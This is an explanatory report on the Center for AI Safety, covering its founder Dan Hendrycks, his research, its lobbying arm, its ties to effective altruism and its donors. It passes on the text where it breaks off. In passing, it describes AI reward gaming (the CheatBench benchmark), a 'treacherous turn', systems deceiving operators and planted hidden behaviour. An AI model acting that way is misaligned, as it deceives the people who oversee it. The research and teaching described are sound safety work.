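# The Center for AI Safety: its founder, its funders, its lobbying arm and its relation to effective altruism

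## What the Center for AI Safety is, and what "academic" and "effective altruist" mean here

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a nonprofit in San Francisco that works on the risks of artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher with a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, founded it in 2022 with Oliver Zhang and still runs it. CAIS is best known for a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which it published in May 2023 and which hundreds of researchers and public figures signed. The similarly named Center for AI Policy is a different group.

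The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says on the front page of its website, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, that its purpose is to reduce the risks AI poses to society at large through research, field-building and advocacy. Its researchers write papers and build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. One benchmark, CheatBench, released in September 2026, measures reward gaming, where an AI agent collects the score for a task without doing what the task was meant to require. Field-building means bringing other people into the subject. CAIS gives researchers free use of a computing cluster, offers a textbook and courses, and has put up $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, according to its *Work overview*. *Help us mitigate AI risks*, the center's appeal to donors, lists advising government bodies and promoting AI safety more broadly under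 advocacy.

CAIS's emphasis has shifted somewhat since its founding. In June 2026 it appointed its first president, Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and set up a Frontier Security Institute in Washington to work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. The press release, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), lists the center's methods as technical research, policy advising and public engagement. That list omits field-building, though it is among Kim's duties.

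An organization like CAIS might be called either an academic research center or a member of the effective altruism network. Both labels are loose enough that two people could agree on every fact about CAIS and still disagree about which one fits.

### A charity and a lobbying body

CAIS is a 501(c)(3), the US nonprofit category that includes charities, schools and scientific organizations. Its separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization. The Action Fund describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy group for policies that keep the United States ahead in AI and protect it from AI-related threats to national security.

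*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, explains how the rules for 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organizations differ. A 501(c)(3) must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its activities. In return, its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, which donors to a 501(c)(4) generally cannot do. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit. The IRS, the US tax agency, allows lobbying to be its "sole or primary activity" and permits some election work as long as that stays secondary.

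Most charities' lobbying is judged by the vague "no substantial part" standard, which depends on the facts of each case. A charity can instead elect a numerical test, which lets it spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $5 million a year could spend $400,000 of it on lobbying, and one that spends $17 million would reach the ceiling. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it loses its exemption if it regularly spends more than 150 percent of the limit.

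Lobbying also has a narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech. According to Chung, it means contacting legislators about legislation or urging the public to do so. Nonpartisan research and discussion of broad social issues can fall outside the definition, but an appeal to the public on a general policy may count even if it names no bill. A charity can therefore do a fair amount of advocacy before it needs a sister organization.

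Tax status does not help in choosing between the labels "academic" and "effective altruist", since private universities and many effective altruist charities are all 501(c)(3)s. It does limit the evidence about funding, because nonprofits report their large donors to the IRS but the donors' identities generally aren't made public. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on funders that choose to publish their grants.

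### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) is both a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and a social network of people, groups and donors around that aim. The name dates from 2011, when Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours chose it for their joint umbrella body. *Find the best ways to help others*, on the movement's website, describes EA as a philosophy and a global network, and says it is not a charity. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that EA had about 7,400 active members, extrapolating from a survey that asked people how engaged they were.

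Effective altruists choose causes by comparing how much good it would do to solve each problem, how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and how much other people already spend on it. *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction on the movement's forum, uses AI alignment (roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) as its example of an odd-sounding issue that was worth taking up because others had neglected it.

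Many in the movement also hold longtermism, the view that people who will live in the distant future matter morally. On this view, the loss from human extinction includes everyone who would have lived afterwards, so even a small reduction in its probability can outweigh most other ways of doing good. The term "existential risk" covers both extinction and a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety field to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analyzed advanced AI as an existential risk, and describes EA as a heavy influence on its later direction.

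Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how that influence spread. They describe three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) that brought several communities together, and four channels that carried the ideas: careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A summary of the research at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy adds that members of this community work throughout the tech industry, academia and policy organizations. An AI safety group that started in 2022 probably could not have avoided some contact with effective altruists, so contact alone is weak evidence that a group belongs to the movement.

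Funding is stronger evidence, and in 2022 the effective altruism movement had more money than it could readily spend. In July 2021, 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion. That included $22.5 billion from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants for Good Ventures to make and is now called Coefficient Giving. It also included $16.5 billion expected from the team behind FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. 80,000 Hours warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion and that FTX might lose 80 percent of its value in a crash.

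The FTX figure had grown by May 2022, when MacAskill (2022), in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion and reported that he meant to give away essentially all of it. MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, also named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as an active donor. FTX's grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, hoped to give out between $100 million and $1 billion that year. MacAskill worried about where the money could go, because AI risk was one of several fields with few or no organizations able to use such sums well. Hendrycks and Zhang founded CAIS that same year, and FTX went bankrupt in November.

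### Five tests, and a comparison at Berkeley

In this report, an academic organization is one that is based at a university or meets a university's working standards of peer-reviewed research, teaching and independence from sponsors. An EA-network organization has ties to the effective altruism movement through its people, money, ideas or conduct, whether or not it uses the label. An organization can be both, or it can be neither, as an advocacy group with corporate donors and no peer-reviewed work would be.

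| Test | Evidence for "academic" | Evidence for "EA-network" |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional home and governance | A university parent, a tenured head, review from outside | A parent body, sponsor or board from within the movement |
| Origins of founders and staff | Doctoral training, faculty posts, students who go on to such posts | Earlier jobs, fellowships or recruitment through EA groups |
| Who pays | University budgets, public science grants, foundations without EA ties | Open Philanthropy, the FTX donors, EA Funds and similar sources |
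| What it produces and who reviews it | Peer-reviewed papers, accredited teaching, results that outsiders can check | Forum posts, forecasts and other work that mainly insiders judge |
| Self-description and conduct | Presents itself as a scholarly body and acts like one | Uses the label, appears at EA events, plans jointly with EA groups |

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a useful comparison because it also works on the safety of advanced AI and nobody disputes that it is academic. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has led it since 2016.

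At the University of California, people outside a research center decide whether it may exist. Under *Regents Policy 2307*, a tenured professor normally heads an organized research unit, and no unit may continue without periodic review. The university's *Research Units* describes a lighter type of center, which a campus chancellor approves after consulting the academic senate and for which the campus may set its own terms of review. CAIS is a free-standing charity, so no dean or senate can close it. It can hire and change course quickly, but it lacks that outside check. Its director had only recently finished his doctorate when he started it. A tenured director would have some protection against funders, since he would keep his professorship if a sponsor withdrew.

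The staff of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is mostly what one would expect of a university center. *Our People*, its staff list, names professors from Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, along with postdoctoral fellows, and some of them study public health or news recommendation rather than catastrophic risk. But CHAI also has links to the other network. Andrew Critch, a part-time research scientist there, used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit, and supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants in the field. An outside charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, pays Russell's assistant.

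Open Philanthropy also funded CHAI, recommending $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center in 2016, according to its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Russell's other research funding at the time came to about $2.1 million, most of it spread over ten years, from the Leverhulme Trust, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a center without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon.

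Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records another $200,000, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246, bringing the three grants to $17,710,796. Open Philanthropy separately recommended $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its work with CHAI. The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists about $780,000 more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $120,000 from EA Funds by June 2022.

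A Berkeley research center led by a senior professor is academic even if it takes EA money, so funding alone cannot decide whether an organization is academic. Open Philanthropy funded the center partly for its academic setting, hoping that a well-funded center at a major university would secure a place for safety research within mainstream computer science. Funding is still evidence of a tie to the EA network, and stronger evidence when an organization could not have started or survived without it. It may also affect the work. MacAskill worried that people would come to believe whatever helped them get funded, and he hoped that a wider range of funders would reduce this danger.

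Research papers do not cleanly separate academic work from effective altruist work, since EA donors also fund and value research. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare the movement's work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their philanthropy. Who could have rejected a paper is a better guide. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, describes the field's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and proposes formal rules for disclosure and verification so that outsiders can challenge its claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual world and so avoided academia's drawbacks, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

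CHAI's best-known work did go through ordinary peer review, where reviewers with no stake in effective altruism could have rejected it. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2016, models a person and a machine as partners who both gain when the person's preferences are met, although only the person knows them.

An organization can easily change how it describes itself, so its conduct deserves more weight. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's forum, reports a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. People can drop the name without leaving the network. Public criticism of the movement, like Hendrycks's, is harder to make and so is stronger evidence, as is refusing to cooperate or breaking with a funder. Praise from effective altruists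 is weaker evidence, because the recipient may have done nothing to seek it. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended CHAI as one of four organizations working to safeguard the long-term future. Russell did choose to speak at an Effective Altruism Global conference in 2015, and he spoke as a Berkeley professor.

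## Dan Hendrycks's research at Berkeley and the founding of the center, to 2022

Hendrycks grew up in an evangelical Christian household in Marshfield, Missouri. Scharfenberg's Boston Globe profile, *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, calls him "an evangelical turned computer scientist". He earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2018 and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley in 2022, with Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song as his advisers.

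Hendrycks has credited 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers group, with steering him towards AI safety. He has also named Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an influence. *Superintelligence* argues that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals they never intended, and that they might not get a second chance to correct it. Many effective altruists came to the subject by the same route, so the evidence suggests that Hendrycks came to it through the EA network, although he has since denied being an effective altruist.

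As a doctoral student, Hendrycks held a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research, and an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Dan Hendrycks*. A fellowship probably gives a funder less influence than a grant to an organization does, because a doctoral student answers to his advisers and department. But Open Philanthropy had chosen to support Hendrycks before he founded the center.

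### The GELU activation function

Hendrycks wrote his first paper as an undergraduate, during an internship at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, where he found his subject in the first week. He said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*) that he already meant to work on safety but first wanted to show that he could do ordinary machine learning research.

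A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. This function must be nonlinear, because a stack of purely linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. In 2016 a common choice was the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has a sharp corner at zero, and Hendrycks wanted a natural way to smooth it.

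Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, got there by way of dropout, a training method that sets some units to zero at random so that the network does not lean too heavily on any of them. In their version the chance of survival depends on the input. A unit with input x keeps its value with probability Φ(x) and otherwise becomes zero. Here Φ(x) is the normal cumulative distribution, meaning the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out no higher than x. The average result is

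Φ(x) · x + (1 − Φ(x)) · 0 = x · Φ(x)

and the GELU is this average, so a network that uses it involves no randomness at this step.

| Input x | Φ(x) | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.004 |
| −2 | 0.023 | 0 | −0.046 |
| −1 | 0.159 | 0 | −0.159 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 2 | 1.954 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 3 | 2.996 |

The two functions are almost identical far from zero. The GELU lets small negative inputs through in weakened form, and its minimum is about −0.17, near x = −0.75.

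The gains were small but consistent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the median error was 7.89 percent with the GELU, 8.16 percent with the ReLU and 8.41 percent with a third function, the ELU. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 20.74, 21.77 and 22.98 percent. In speech recognition, the GELU beat the ReLU by only 0.2 percentage points. Hendrycks compared the function on the podcast to audio filters, which also tend to do better when they are smooth. He did not claim to have a theory of why the function works, and said, "It just tends to work better."

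Other researchers widely adopted GELU. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), a paper on game-playing agents, names Google's language model BERT and OpenAI's GPT as its most notable applications. The GELU paper was still Hendrycks's most cited when he recorded the podcast.

A better activation function helps any network at any task, so the GELU paper wasn't safety research. Hendrycks himself described that first week as capabilities research. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research*, an overview of its work, rules out research that improves safety only by making models more capable in general, so the GELU would be an odd project for the center today. But it gave Hendrycks a reputation among machine learning researchers who had no interest in catastrophic risk, the people he later tried to recruit.

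### Catching a classifier's mistakes

A few months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel published *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which, unlike their previous paper, had safety as a motive. They wanted a way to tell when a classifier has made a mistake, or when its input is "out of distribution", meaning unlike its training data. Their example was a medical model that gives a confident diagnosis when it should pass the case to a doctor. They added that estimating when a model is in error matters greatly to AI safety.

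A classifier gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. The softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose an image gets 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so "cat" gets a probability of 87 percent. If its score rises to 5, its probability rises to 95 percent. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest lead in the scores becomes near-certainty in the probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognized handwritten digits, it gave the digit it rated most likely an average probability of 91 percent.

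The highest probability a classifier gives to any answer is useless as a measure of confidence, but Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it was usually higher when the classifier was right and the input familiar. Their baseline therefore flags an input if this probability, max p(y = k | x) over all classes k, falls below a chosen threshold. The method needs no retraining.

They scored the baseline with AUROC, a measure that doesn't require choosing a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50 percent. The baseline scored 95 percent at telling CIFAR-10's photographs from pictures of scenes, and 85 percent at telling handwritten digits from letters in printed typefaces. It did worse when the unfamiliar material was close to the familiar. With a network trained on the Wall Street Journal,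 it scored 80 percent at spotting words from tweets but only 61 percent at spotting words from blogs. It scored 93 percent at catching errors on CIFAR-10, even though the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80 percent.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also set standard tasks and invited others to improve on their results. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), by another group, introduced a method that better separated familiar from unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, it cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7 percent to 4.3 percent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the baseline paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its method as still not easy to beat. Hendrycks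 co-wrote that survey, so the 2017 method is better evidence that the baseline paper mattered to independent researchers.

### The doctorate and the MMLU benchmark

At Berkeley, Hendrycks continued to build tests that other researchers could compete on. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), describes ImageNet-C, which he made with Thomas Dietterich. They applied 75 corruptions, including blur, noise and simulated weather, to the evaluation images of ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition. Researchers train a model on the clean images and test it on the corrupted ones. Using a fixed and varied list of corruptions kept researchers from choosing the ones on which their own method did best, and made it harder to tune a model to the test.

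The thesis also covers methods such as Outlier Exposure, which trains a model on odd examples as well as its normal data and penalizes it for giving any answer a high probability on the odd ones. A model trained this way to tell cats from dogs, with rhinos and telephones as the odd examples, would also give its answers lower probabilities when shown airplanes, which were not in its training data.

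The chapter on alignment covers two studies of machine ethics. In one, Hendrycks and his co-authors tested whether language models could represent five systems of value, including utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. In the other, they marked every morally significant event in hundreds of thousands of lines of source code from text adventure games, then used a separate model to block an agent's unethical actions. This work is closer to what effective altruists meant by alignment than the thesis's work on blurred photographs, but it also consists of datasets and measured results.

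Hendrycks's academic training met nearly all the usual standards. Steinhardt chaired his thesis committee and Song co-chaired it, with Dietterich and the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny as the other members. The baseline paper, Outlier Exposure and the ethics papers all went through peer review at leading machine learning conferences.

Hendrycks's most famous work as a doctoral student, the benchmark now called MMLU, is not in his thesis. He introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), written with Song, Steinhardt, Collin Burns, Steven Basart, Andy Zou and Mantas Mazeika. The benchmark contains almost 16,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, law and medicine. The questions range from elementary to professional level. In the usual version of the test, the prompt includes five answered examples from the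 same subject before each new question.

Random guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25 percent. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, and smaller versions did little better than chance. Small models stayed near chance for years. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) reports 28.1 percent for a model with three billion parameters, the highest score among the four models it compares at that size. The leading models have since passed 90 percent, and MMLU no longer distinguishes between them.

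MMLU measures what a model knows, and a high score doesn't show that the model is safe. Like the GELU, it made Hendrycks known among people who build AI systems. Some of the group that produced it later worked with the center. Mazeika signed the post advertising the center's first program, and Basart helped design its course.

### From faulty classifiers to extinction

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, set out an agenda for the field as a whole. Nicholas Carlini worked at Google, and a third author, John Schulman, at OpenAI. With Steinhardt, the fourth, they divided safety research into four problems:

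- Robustness, or withstanding hazards. A robust system keeps working when someone attacks it or when something very unusual happens.
- Monitoring, or identifying hazards. This includes the detection of unfamiliar inputs and of hidden behavior that an attacker has planted in a model.
- Alignment, or steering a system towards what people want.
- Systemic safety, or reducing the dangers that surround a system once people put it to use, for instance by improving computer security.

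"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" addressed machine learning researchers and argued from premises they already accepted. Models were growing quickly, companies were using them where mistakes can do serious harm, and safety research is routine for other powerful technologies. The abstract does not mention extinction. It calls the four problems "ready for research", so a doctoral student could start on one without first settling any argument about superintelligence. Effective altruists had usually started from the prospect of human extinction and reasoned back to what to study.

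In June 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a guide for researchers who want to work out how a project affects the chance of catastrophe. It covers how to make present systems safer with methods from safety engineering, how to influence the safety of future systems, and how to improve the balance between safety and general capability.

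Safety engineering splits a risk into a hazard and people's exposure and vulnerability to it. In a flood, these are the water, the houses on the plain and the weakness of their walls. Hendrycks applied the same division in his thesis. Alignment removes hazards that come from the AI system itself, while reliability reduces exposure and vulnerability. This connects the work on faulty image classifiers to an argument about extinction. How much it contributes is open to dispute, because a method that detects odd photographs may not detect a system that is deceiving its operators.

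The balance between safety and capability is the more contentious idea. More capable models often do better on safety tests too, so a researcher can report a safety gain that would have come anyway as models improved. If the danger also grows with capability, such work may leave the world no safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore wanted researchers to seek methods that improve safety without adding much to general capability. One paper in the thesis fits this rule fairly well. Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mazeika found that pre-training a network on a large general dataset barely changed its ordinary accuracy but made it much harder to fool. Their version of the method resisted attacks better than the previous best by about 10 percentage points.

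Hendrycks was also writing for readers of online forums, which he had used as a student. TIME recounts a 2021 post in which he predicted Elon Musk's return to AI development. In 2022 he and Thomas Woodside published a series called Pragmatic AI Safety on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where many people interested in existential risk from AI write. Readers there already accepted that the risk was real, but he had to persuade them that it was worth working on within ordinary machine learning, through experiments, benchmarks and published papers.

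In August 2022, Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang posted *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* on the EA Forum under the account names TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022). They wrote that most existing introductions to AI safety assumed a reader who was unusually open to the idea of existential risk. Efforts to recruit more machine learning researchers could not assume that openness.

Hendrycks had spent eight months on the course, which follows the order of that argument. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, it opens with a review of deep learning and some safety engineering, works through the four problems of the 2021 paper, and leaves the main discussion of existential risk for the end. The hazards listed there include:

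- proxy gaming, where a system exploits a flaw in the measure of success it was given
- the treacherous turn, where a system behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to
- value lock-in, where powerful AI fixes one set of values in place for good
- weaponization and persuasive AI, where people need not lose control of a system for it to do great harm

Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang designed the course like a university course, with lectures, readings and assignments, and hoped that university teachers would adopt it. In the final assignment, students evaluate the arguments for AI safety for themselves.

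### Hendrycks and Zhang set up the center

According to TIME, CAIS was founded after Hendrycks finished his doctorate, but preparations began before he had finished. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H et al., 2022), posted on May 4, 2022, during the semester in which he submitted his thesis, invited undergraduates to apply for a paid summer of study. Zhang and Mazeika were among the co-authors. The post places Hendrycks at UC Berkeley and does not mention a center. By August, the course announcement described the course as a project of the Center for AI Safety.

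Zhang seems to have come from student programs on existential risk. In April 2022, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) advertised a scheme, run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, that paired aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. The name "ozhang" very probably refers to Oliver Zhang. The scheme sought applicants who had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course popular in effective altruist circles. That autumn the initiative's *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* listed Hendrycks as a mentor, alongside established figures in the field such as Evan Hubinger and Nate Soares. So before the center was a year old, both founders had worked with a university group devoted to existential risk, though neither role shows that they came up through an effective altruism student club.

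According to the post's *Program Overview*, students in the summer program would spend nine weeks on machine learning, using public lectures from MIT, the University of Michigan and New York University, and then on safety, using Hendrycks's lectures. Those who finished would receive $4,500 from an FTX Future Fund regranting program. The organizers argued that no university was then devoting several weeks of teaching to AI safety.

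Woodside, who managed the program, reported 63 graduates and 41 dropouts in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. Some students had assumed that the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration, and eight of the dropouts had plagiarized. Women were much more likely than men to leave. In a survey that did not cover the dropouts, 44 graduates said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. Woodside thought in hindsight that he should have assigned more arguments against the case for AI risk.

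Ninety percent of the graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29 percent had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. The 90 percent figure does not show how many belonged to the effective altruism movement, because the question combined the movement with AI safety, and one conversation might have been enough for a yes. Still, the plan had been to reach people outside the existing circle. Hendrycks had built the course for skeptical machine learning researchers, but its first students were mostly undergraduates who already knew the arguments.

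Much of this is probably because the organizers advertised on the EA Forum, where they already had readers. They were in a hurry, having started only a few weeks earlier, and took applications for less than a month. The visiting speakers included Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and his colleague Joseph Carlsmith, but also David Krueger and Sam Bowman, both university researchers in machine learning.

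The center soon advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for a project manager, an operations manager, a research engineer and a chief of staff, all to work in person in San Francisco. It said its mission was to promote attention to safety and existential risk "in the broader ML community". It hoped that most machine learning researchers would eventually know the arguments about AI risk and that many would work on it directly. By 2023, according to TIME, the center had more than a dozen employees.

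A shorter course followed in the autumn. The Center for AI Safety's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* offered students with some deep learning experience eight weeks of Hendrycks's safety material, without the introductory lectures. The center also ran prize competitions. At least one of them ended because, as Oliver Z told a forum user, it had lost its funding when FTX collapsed.

### The argument over the word "Center"

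Commenters on LessWrong complained about the name in 2023, in a discussion of Hendrycks's new role as an adviser to Musk's company xAI. The main critic argued that "the Center for AI Safety" implied a long record of leadership, or broad support from others in the field, and that Hendrycks had neither when he chose it. Older groups had done more to develop the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had helped to define it, Bostrom's institute at Oxford had produced *Superintelligence*, and the Future of Life Institute had organized an early conference. Almost none of the older groups had "AI safety" in their names, and a newcomer searching for those words would find Hendrycks's website first.

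In the critic's view, people in the field share a reputation, and CAIS was drawing on it in ways that those who had built it could not check. The critic also objected to the acronym because Eric Drexler, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had already used CAIS for "comprehensive AI services", his account of how advanced AI might develop.

A defender replied that Hendrycks had spent his entire doctorate on AI safety, had done some of the most influential work on robustness and on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and had written "Unsolved Problems". The defender considered "center" just another word for "institute", one that other groups also use, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The critic accepted the word for Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, but only because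 the critic thought both men had the standing to use it.

The defender is right about Hendrycks's record, since the baseline paper gave AI safety as a reason for its research in 2016, six years before the center opened. But the critic's claim about leadership still holds, because Hendrycks had led research papers but not a field. The two also seem to have had different work in mind. Machine learning researchers would recognize ImageNet-C as a contribution to safety. The defender conceded that some LessWrong readers would value it less, but thought they would be mistaken.

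The critic thought that CAIS's statement on extinction risk had given the field more credibility than the name had taken away. The worry about names faded after the Center for AI Policy and the AI Policy Institute launched within a month of each other.

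## Who has paid for the center, 2022 to 2026

FTX provided almost all of CAIS's funding in its first year. Open Philanthropy then became its main donor and made its last grant to CAIS in October 2023. CAIS has since raised money from other donors, but outsiders can identify only some of them.

US charities report their finances to the IRS every year on Form 990, but the public version usually leaves out donors' names. Foundations and grantmaking charities must list the grants they make, so we can look for CAIS in their returns. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* does this for 2023 and 2024 and finds $13.0 million from nine donors. The table combines the larger of these gifts with grants that funders announced and with FTX's figure for what it paid.

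| Date | Donor | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2022 | FTX | at least $6,500,000 | Not public |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop, prizes |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 | General support |
| July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $22,000 | General support |
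| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,866,559 | Exit grant |
| Late 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $909,154 | General support |
| 2023 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,455,200 | "Sciences" |
| 2024 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,050,540 | "Sciences" |
| 2024 | Georgetown University | $360,869 | Subaward |
| 2024 | OpenAI's nonprofit | $333,333 | AI safety research |
| 2024 | Vanguard Charitable | $216,000 | General |
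| 2024 | Manifold for Charity | $190,000 | Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models |
| 2024 | Vivian & Paul Olum Charitable Foundation | $100,000 | General |
| 2023 and 2024 | Daffy Charitable Fund | $100,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $289,000 | General support |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $135,000, plus $357,000 listed separately | General support |

Adding up the whole column might count some money twice. The table gives Open Philanthropy's grants only once, although Good Ventures, which pays them, lists them too. But the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $1,455,200 in 2023 is within $200 of the sum of Open Philanthropy's February grant and the $22,000 that the Future of Life Institute's *Center for AI Safety, Inc* (2023) records. Good Ventures includes the February grant on its website, but Grantable's list of Good Ventures' 2023 payments contains only the two larger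 general grants. The February grant and the $22,000 may therefore have reached CAIS through the community foundation, though the match could also be a coincidence.

### FTX and the first tax return

CAIS became a legal entity in April 2022, and FTX paid it from May to September, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). FTX's new managers later told a bankruptcy court that the payments totaled at least $6.5 million, as Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports.

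CAIS reported contributions of $6,658,500 and total revenue of $6,660,060 on its 2022 return, which Intellispect reproduces. FTX, which gave $6.5 million, therefore supplied at least 97.6 percent of the center's revenue that year, and all other donors together gave at most $158,500. Open Philanthropy's first grant, of $5.16 million, is dated November 2022, but the year's revenue was too small to include both that grant and FTX's money, and Good Ventures recorded the grant as paid in 2023. CAIS reported no government grants and no income from selling services for 2022.

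CAIS spent only $816,760 that year, including $92,893 for premises. It had five employees and paid Hendrycks $119,465. The other two board members, Zhang and Rune Kvist, each worked about five hours a week without pay. At the end of December the center had $5.9 million in cash.

Nearly all of its net assets carried donor restrictions, so CAIS could use the money only for certain purposes or in a certain period. The restricted balance was $5,841,740, exactly the year's contributions minus the year's spending. CAIS therefore seems to have treated every gift as restricted, including FTX's. The figures don't show what the restrictions were. A list of approved projects would give a donor much more influence over the research than a spending deadline would.

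When FTX went bankrupt in November, CAIS probably still had most of the money it had received from FTX. If FTX's creditors had demanded the full $6.5 million back on the last day of the year, the center would have been about $657,000 short, since its net assets were $5,843,300. Open Philanthropy's first grant was large enough to cover that shortfall and leave about $4.5 million for operations.

Open Philanthropy recommended that grant in the month FTX collapsed. Its short public notice does not mention FTX, and Open Philanthropy and CAIS may already have been discussing a grant. Whatever the intention, one donor with close ties to effective altruism replaced another before CAIS had to look elsewhere.

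### The FTX estate's demand for information

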